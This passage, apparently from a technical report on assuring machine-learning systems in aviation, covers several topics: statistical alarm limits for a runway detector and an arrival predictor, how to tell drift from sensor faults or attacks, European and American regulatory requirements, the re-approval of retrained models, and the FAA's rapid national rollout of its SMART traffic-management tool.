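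Suppose pilots complain about false warnings, and the airline makes the runway monitor less sensitive. If the monitor then catches 80 percent of errors instead of 90, the permitted error rate in the earlier calculation falls from about 9 to 5 in 100,000 approaches. The detector still makes 3 errors in 100,000 approaches, so the permitted rate is now less than twice the actual rate, down from three times. An alarm at the tenth error in 150,000 approaches would now come too late, because that rate, nearly 7 in 100,000, is already above the new limit.

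Denney and Pai propose dynamic assurance, which uses service data to keep checking that the risk still matches the approved level. They link each safeguard to an indicator, which consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure (such as a number of flights). They use new data to update the safeguard's estimated reliability and recalculate the risk of an accident.

Their example is an aircraft that taxis with the help of a neural network and could run off the side of the runway. One safeguard disengages the network when it cannot be trusted. In testing, this worked 24 times out of 32, or 75 percent. In service, the operator lets the aircraft stray further before disengaging, and by the original standard the safeguard then works only 6 times out of 10. Combining the tests with the service data gives a new estimate:

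$$\frac{24 + 6}{32 + 10} = 0.714$$

The estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured also rises, from 5 to 6.7 percent. Together, these changes increase the estimated chance of running off the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations, a factor of 1.49. The risk stays in the same broad category, so someone who looked only at the category would see no change.

The operator then also delays the emergency braking. The estimated risk rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original level and above the target. Even at that risk, 1,000 taxi operations would have a 79 percent chance of passing without an accident, which is a good reason to measure safeguards instead of waiting for accidents.

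However, the example's indicator is much too sensitive. It allows at most two failed disengagements in ten operations. A safeguard that still worked 75 percent of the time, as it did in testing, would exceed that limit in 47 percent of ten-operation periods. Four or more failures would occur by chance 22 percent of the time, so the first increase in risk might not be real. With 100 operations and a limit of 32 failures, the false-alarm rate would be about 4 percent, and the indicator would detect a fall in the safeguard's success rate from 75 to 60 percent about 94 percent of the time.

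The target in the example allows one accident per million taxi operations overall. Denney and Pai scale this to one in 100,000 for conditions that make up a tenth of operations, but this leaves no allowance for the other nine tenths. The original risk of 1.6 in 100,000 exceeds even the scaled target, although they assume for the example that it is acceptable. An operator using the method would first have to divide the allowance among all conditions.

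Denney and Pai suggest tracking the ratio of current to approved risk over time, since a steady rise would point to practical drift. For the runway detector, the airline should also record every change to the monitor's settings and every time a crew overrides it. Without these records, engineers could see that the risk had risen but not which decision had raised it.

### Telling sensor faults, drift, overload and attacks apart

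An alarm limit shows that something has changed, but the right response depends on the cause. Retraining will not clean a lens, and a faster computer will not remove a false satellite signal. The pattern of affected flights is often the best clue:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | One aircraft, at many airports | Compare with a second sensor or replace the camera |
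| Drift | Many aircraft at one place or in one condition, day after day | Look for a known change, such as new lights, and compare with confirmed outcomes |
| Overload | Many flights at busy times, with late answers or old data | Replay the same inputs on an idle computer |
| Attack | Many aircraft in one area, or inputs that contradict an independent source | Compare with radar and check where the data came from |

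Replay is a good first test because a frozen model should give nearly the same answer to the same input. If the replay gives the right answer, the original problem was probably in the computer, its timing or its software. If it repeats the wrong answer, engineers should examine the inputs and the model.

They can then count errors by aircraft and by airport. Suppose a fleet of 100 equally busy aircraft has ten errors in a year, and three come from the same aircraft. The chance that at least one aircraft would have three or more by coincidence is only about 1 percent, so that aircraft's camera is the likely cause. Three errors at an airport that handles 20 percent of the landings would be much weaker evidence of a problem there, because at least that many would occur by chance in about a third of years.

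The patterns can overlap. A faulty weather sensor at an airport affects every arrival prediction there and looks like drift. A thunderstorm can overload the computer and change the mix of inputs on the same afternoon. An attacker can also imitate slow drift, so data from an independent source such as radar is stronger evidence than the shape of the error curve.

The closest benchmark for this kind of diagnosis comes from household robotics. In *TRACE*, Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) altered 1,918 recordings of simulated household tasks by moving objects, making the software misidentify things, changing its actions, adding rules or handing control to a human. They trained models to identify which part of the system the problem affected, who was responsible, what caused it and when it started.

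The models identified the affected part more accurately than the cause, with macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over all categories) of about 0.70 to 0.76 for the part and 0.41 to 0.51 for the cause. When the models got the affected part wrong, they usually confused a change in the world with a mistaken observation of it. Aviation engineers face the same difficulty when deciding whether a runway looks different because of new lights or a failing camera.

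The benchmark also fits aviation poorly because it has no overload or deliberate attacks, and the researchers inserted each problem cleanly into a short task. Zuniga and colleagues have not tested whether the results carry over to other settings. They also found that one data field revealed almost exactly when each problem began. A model found the exact starting step in 98 percent of cases with that field and in 22 percent without it. Anyone who tests a diagnostic tool on artificial aviation faults should look for similar giveaways.

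### A ladder of actions

ICAO's manual, as published by Uniting Aviation, advises turning safety findings into plans that state who needs to do what and by when. The ladder below combines that advice with EASA's objectives and the calculations for the two example systems. No regulator prescribes it, and its numbers and deadlines are illustrative.

| Action | Evidence: runway detector | Evidence: arrival predictor | Deadline | Who decides |
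|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Seven errors in a year, or any error that guided an aircraft without a warning | A CUSUM alarm | Start within one working day | The engineer in charge of monitoring |
| Restrict conditions | Errors cluster at one runway or in one kind of light | The bias affects one airport | Before the next use in those conditions | The head of flight operations or the traffic-flow supervisor |
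| Revert to an earlier version or system | Errors began with an update, and the earlier approved version handles the same recordings correctly | Larger errors than the existing system for a week | Within seven days | The manufacturer's chief engineer or the service's technical director |
| Withdraw | Ten errors in a year, or a serious fault with no safe restriction | Inputs that nobody can trust | Before the next use | The executive accountable for safety |

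The limit for an investigation can be lower than the limit for withdrawal because a needless investigation is less disruptive than a needless withdrawal. At its normal error rate, the runway detector would reach seven errors in 17 percent of years and ten in 1.7 percent. A single error that guides an aircraft without a warning justifies an urgent investigation but not automatic withdrawal. The fleet has 4.5 errors a year and 10.9 percent of them get past the monitor and fallback, so one such error should occur about every two years even when nothing has changed. If that seems unacceptable, the safety assessment should not have rated the failure as major.

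The deadlines should depend on how quickly harm could build up. At the permitted error rate, another week of investigation adds an average of 0.03 unwarned failures across the fleet. If the error rate rises to 100 times its normal value, the fleet has about one unwarned failure every seven or eight days, so the operator should restrict or withdraw the detector before looking for the cause. Within a single approach, there is no time for a human decision, so run-time assurance has to switch to the fallback automatically or warn the pilot.

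Reverting to the previous version works best after a faulty update. If the airport's lights have changed, the previous version of the runway detector probably has the same problem, since its training data are even older. For the arrival predictor, EUROCONTROL's existing system is a better fallback, provided the same bad data have not affected both. Before withdrawing a tool everywhere, the operator has to check that the fallback can handle the extra demand.

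For certified aircraft equipment, the manufacturer and the authority are involved in the response as well as the operator. European rules require the manufacturer to collect and analyse reports of failures, and to report and investigate potentially unsafe conditions. If a condition is unsafe, the authority decides what must be done and by when, and issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order that applies to every affected aircraft.

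The operator also needs a rule for returning the tool to service, or people will tend to switch it back on as soon as the alarm stops. Before then, the operator should know what caused the errors, and the correction should work on recordings of them. A retrained model also needs approval. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the corrected detector makes fewer than 9 errors in 100,000 approaches takes about 33,000 approaches without an error, or 81 days for the example fleet. The detector can collect that evidence in shadow mode while pilots land by other means.

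## What regulators require, and the FAA's SMART tool

Before retraining a model after an alarm, an operator has to know which rules apply. Few of the documents on aviation AI are binding yet, so approval still depends mostly on the general safety rules for aircraft and air traffic systems.

| Document | Status | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Law | Mainly the EU itself, when it writes aviation rules on AI |
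| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | Guidance | Nobody, unless EASA applies parts of it to a project |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | Proposal | Nobody yet |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Draft guidance | Nobody yet |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024) | Plan | Nobody |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Instruction from the White House budget office | US federal agencies, including the FAA |
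| Joint SAE and EUROCAE standard | In preparation when EASA published Issue 02 | Nobody, unless an authority or a contract adopts it |

### Europe's rules and proposals

European aviation regulations are binding. EASA also publishes acceptable means of compliance, which are methods it has agreed in advance will satisfy a rule. An applicant may use another method but must show that it also satisfies the rule.

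Issue 02, which contains objectives such as LM-13 on robustness and SA-03 on alarm thresholds, has neither status. EASA calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. Until formal rules exist, EASA can use a document called a certification review item to refer to the material in a single project's requirements. This can make an otherwise optional objective hard for that project's manufacturer to avoid.

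EASA took the first step towards formal rules with NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, stay accurate and robust throughout their lives, and resist attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. If a system keeps learning in service, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs. Under Article 108, the EU must take these requirements into account when it writes rules for several areas of aviation.

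The proposal covers those areas first, but EASA wants a framework that it can later extend to the rest of aviation. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would fit the general specifications into the rules for each area. In September 2026, it was still presenting NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 to other aviation authorities as proposals.

Proposed Issue 03 extends EASA's guidance to Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be elsewhere or not involved during the operation. Issue 02 covers only Level 1, where AI assists a person, and Level 2, where the two work as a team. The draft also adds symbolic AI, which works from written rules and facts instead of learned parameters. Comments closed on 12 August 2026. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current AI roadmap.

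### Limits on assurance level and on learning in service

For now, Issue 02 excludes machine-learning parts with items at the two highest assurance levels. Designers of conventional equipment can sometimes lower an item's level because an independent item backs it up, but Issue 02 does not allow this for items inside a machine-learning part. Adding a good monitor to the runway detector would make it safer, but would not by itself bring it within Issue 02's scope.

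The limit largely determines what such a detector can be used for. The earlier example rated the failure as major because it relied on a pilot who could see the runway. In thick fog, the pilot may not notice the error until it is too late, so the same failure could be catastrophic. Issue 02 could therefore allow the detector in clear daylight but not in thick fog.

EASA said in Issue 02 that it would revise the limit as experience grew, but its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions no change. The limit would matter more at Level 3. Without a pilot to catch the error, a failure previously classed as major may become hazardous, and the system would then need an assurance level that EASA does not yet accept for machine learning.

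The draft includes reinforcement learning, but EASA is not necessarily about to allow models that learn in service. A model can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then be frozen before it enters service, as the taxiway-routing model CaTR could. A model that keeps learning in service is much harder to approve because within a week it may differ from the version that was tested. The AI Act's provision on feedback shows that European law allows for such systems in general, but it does not set out how an aviation applicant could get one approved.

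### American documents and the joint standard

The FAA's roadmap also separates frozen models, which it calls "learned" AI, from "learning" AI, and recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses first. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, so applicants cannot comply with it as they would with a rule. Aircraft equipment that uses a neural network must still meet the ordinary requirements on failures.

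M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), covers the government's own use of AI, so it applies to a tool the FAA runs but not to a runway detector that an airline buys. It presumes that AI in traffic control systems is "high-impact". For such AI, an agency has to:

- test it before deployment, in conditions close to those of real use;
- assess its impact, with an independent review;
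- train the people who operate it;
- monitor it afterwards, including for changes in the data or in how people use it;
- keep enough human oversight to intervene.

The fourth duty effectively requires agencies to look for drift, though the memorandum does not specify a statistical test or an alarm limit. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

An agency can avoid these practices by determining in writing that a use is not high-impact, because the AI's output is not a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect safety or rights. A senior official can also waive a practice, and pilot projects of limited scale and duration are exempt under certain conditions.

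SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been developing a joint process standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In March 2024, EASA described it as work in progress and planned to use it to complete its own means of compliance. Once published, the standard would still need recognition from regulators to become an accepted route to approval. DO-178C became the usual route for airborne software only because the FAA and EASA each recognised it in their own documents.

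### Returning a retrained model to service

A retrained model is a new model, even if its code has not changed. Suppose new approach lights have made the runway detector unreliable at one airport, and the manufacturer has collected images of them. Under the objectives in Issue 02, the work before the new version returns to service would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers check where the new images came from, and keep some apart for testing.
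2. They retrain the network and freeze the result.
3. They repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests over the whole ODD, because learning the new lights may have made the network worse at recognising the old ones.
4. They convert the network for the aircraft's processor, then repeat the tests and the timing analysis there.
5. They refit the monitor. A box-abstraction monitor stores values from the old network's last layer, and these mean little for a new network. The baseline for drift alarms also has to start again.
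6. The manufacturer classifies the change and obtains approval for it.
7. Airlines install the new version and keep the old one available.

European rules divide changes to an aircraft's design into minor and major. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. A manufacturer with the right design approval can approve minor changes itself, whereas EASA approves most major ones. Under EASA's guidance, a change to software whose failure would be major is itself major if it alters the code deeply, for instance when engineers rework a program for a new processor. This criterion suits retraining poorly because retraining can change every parameter without altering the code. Manufacturers will probably have to agree on a classification with EASA case by case until the new rules specify one.

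An air traffic provider instead assesses the safety of the change and notifies its authority, which decides whether to review it. If the authority reviews the change, the provider must wait for approval.

The model's errors continue during these steps unless somebody restricts its use. If retraining takes four weeks and approval takes twelve, a correction for a problem that appears in December arrives in late March, when most of the winter is over. At the airport with the new runway, the arrival predictor would make about 11,200 predictions in those 16 weeks, each four minutes short.

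Skipping the tests could be worse, because a model retrained hastily on a few hundred images from one airport could fail at fifty others. Every aircraft would get the same version, so the failures would happen at the same time.

Replaying recorded approaches could avoid some of the delay. The example fleet would take 81 days to fly the 33,000 error-free approaches needed to clear a corrected runway detector. If the manufacturer has kept recordings of that many approaches, 20 processors could run the new network on all of them in about a day. Uncompressed, the recordings would fill about 560 terabytes, which is expensive but possible. However, few of them would show the new lights, so the manufacturer could confirm that the new version is no worse elsewhere much sooner than it could confirm that the original problem is fixed.

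For the arrival predictor, a simple correction outside the model may be enough. EASA's guidance on software at the highest levels does not treat some changes as major if they only move a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. Engineers could do the same here by adding an adjustable offset for each airport, limited to five minutes either way, and testing the whole range before the first approval. With a day-to-day standard deviation of 1.4 minutes, the operator could estimate the bias to within about a minute from a week of landings, if the days are independent. The operator could then set the offset to four minutes without retraining the model.

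A person should set that offset. If the software updated it automatically from each week's errors, the predictor would be learning in service, which Issue 02 does not cover. A week of storms or spoofed positions could also push the offset the wrong way. The runway detector has no equivalent correction, so the quick response is to stop using it at the affected airport. That usually needs no new model, and it relieves much of the pressure to retrain quickly.

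### What SMART predicts and who acts on it

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is the largest current test of these arrangements in air traffic management. According to the FAA's 22 June announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), it analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace restrictions to predict traffic flows and find conflicts before aircraft depart. It is part of a larger system, Flow Management Data and Services, which will become the core technology of the FAA's national command centre. The FAA hopes to identify some delays weeks or months ahead. Air Space Intelligence is supplying both systems under a 12-year contract worth $875 million.

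SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. With so many streams, it is normal for some data to be missing. If each stream worked 99.9 percent of the time and they failed independently, at least one would be down 18 percent of the time. Some losses would hardly matter, but a load test should identify the ones that would.

According to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026), FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. However, Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), says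 local controllers make the final decision. The difference matters if a controller thinks a manager has accepted a bad recommendation.

These checks make SMART less dangerous than a runway detector with the same error rate. Most of its mistakes will probably cause delays and waste fuel, and people have more time to notice them. But a bad reroute can send too many aircraft into one sector, and busy staff may accept it because of automation bias.

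### From three airports to the whole country in 50 days

The FAA launched SMART on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation, ending on 20 December, would come before any wider deployment. But the FAA first extended coverage to the centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November, 50 days after the launch, it announced the expansion to all 22 en route centres.

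The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since the launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. This totals 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons, from fewer than four flights a day. The average time saved is unlikely to be due to chance. If the time saved varied between flights as much as PETA's airborne-time errors, which have a standard deviation of 4.3 minutes, the average over 180 independent flights would be uncertain by only about 0.6 minutes either way.

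The comparison is weak because nobody flew the original routes. The 10 minutes must therefore be an estimate of what would have happened, and the FAA gives its figures without explaining how it made that estimate. The figures also cover only rerouted flights, so they leave out recommendations that specialists rejected and congestion that SMART failed to predict. The congestion forecasts are even harder to judge, because rerouting flights changes the congestion being forecast.

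A sample of 180 flights is also too small to reveal much about rare harm. Even if none of the reroutes caused a problem, the true rate could be as high as one in 60. The first 50 days probably included few thunderstorms and little snow, because Washington gets most of its thunderstorms in summer and most of its snow after December. Completing the 90 days would not have added much of either, and an evaluation of a weather-dependent tool should last a year.

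### The lawmakers' questions and the official replies

On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for the FAA to suspend it. A conversation with the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). But a week later, Beyer joined more than two dozen House Democrats in asking for a pause.

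In their letter of 9 October, the lawmakers asked which models SMART uses, how the FAA had validated their accuracy, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They asked whether officials had completed and signed a safety risk assessment, and whether they had skipped any normal review to meet the launch date. They also requested the metrics for judging whether the 90-day evaluation had succeeded, and the name of whoever would conduct it. Finally, they asked whether the Transportation Department had classed SMART as high-impact under M-25-21, and requested the written decision if it had not.

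An outside authority would ask an applicant most of these questions, but the FAA both runs American air traffic control and oversees its safety, so there is no separate regulator to ask them. On 13 October, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee therefore asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety work on SMART and its performance measures, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

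Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has mainly replied that people stay in charge. At a launch event in September, he said that a human would always manage American airspace and that SMART only supplied better information. He has also called it "dumb AI", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Human control is relevant to how much harm an error could do, but it does not show how often SMART is wrong or whether the specialists would notice. Calling the tool "dumb" has little bearing on M-25-21, which classifies AI by what an agency uses it for, not by how sophisticated it is.

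The Department could argue that SMART falls outside the high-impact category because specialists and managers review every recommendation. That argument is weak if the reviewers accept nearly all of the recommendations, so the acceptance rate is one of the most useful numbers the FAA could publish. The exemption for pilot projects might have covered three airports for 90 days, but it would be hard to apply to every en route centre in the country.

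Three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the United States from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that Duffy ruled out SMART as a cause because it has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in ageing equipment and said they had found no evidence of a cyberattack or interference by AI, although the investigation was still open. Duffy's conclusion is sound if the systems are as separate as he described.

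That answers whether SMART could have disrupted air traffic control, but the disruption may still have affected SMART. Duffy said radar data had become inconsistent that afternoon. If any of that data reached SMART, the failure was an unplanned test of the tool with degraded inputs, and the recorded forecasts would be worth examining.

On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again, saying they had received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART before using it nationwide (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). They asked for the validation data and the safeguards against a SMART outage, and raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment. They wanted answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment to Reuters and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, so it may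 have replied privately.

### What is undisclosed and what did not happen

| Subject | On the public record | Not public when the lawmakers wrote on 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 180 reroutes and their average savings | How often forecasts are right, and how many recommendations staff reject |
| Severe weather | SMART uses weather data | Results during storms |
| Degraded data and outages | SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM | What it does when data are late or missing, and what replaces it if it fails |
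| Success metrics | A planned 90-day evaluation | The metrics, the targets and the evaluator |
| Safety assessment | The lawmakers asked for it | Whether a signed assessment exists |
| Training | Sources told the lawmakers that some staff had days of notice, or none | What training the FAA gave, and to whom |
| Updates | SMART runs in the cloud | Whether its models are frozen, and who approves a new version |

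The right-hand column is not a list of FAA failures, because the FAA may have tested SMART thoroughly without publishing the results, and the complaints about training come from unnamed sources. The only omission the dates establish is that the FAA did not wait the planned 90 days before expanding SMART nationwide. It may have had good reasons, such as early results that met its targets, but people outside the FAA cannot judge that without seeing the targets.

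The last row has received less attention than the others, although it may matter most over a 12-year contract. A cloud system can receive a new version at every centre at once, which makes corrections quick but also means a faulty update can reach every centre. If the FAA does not record which version produced each recommendation, it will also struggle to distinguish drift in the traffic from a change in the software.
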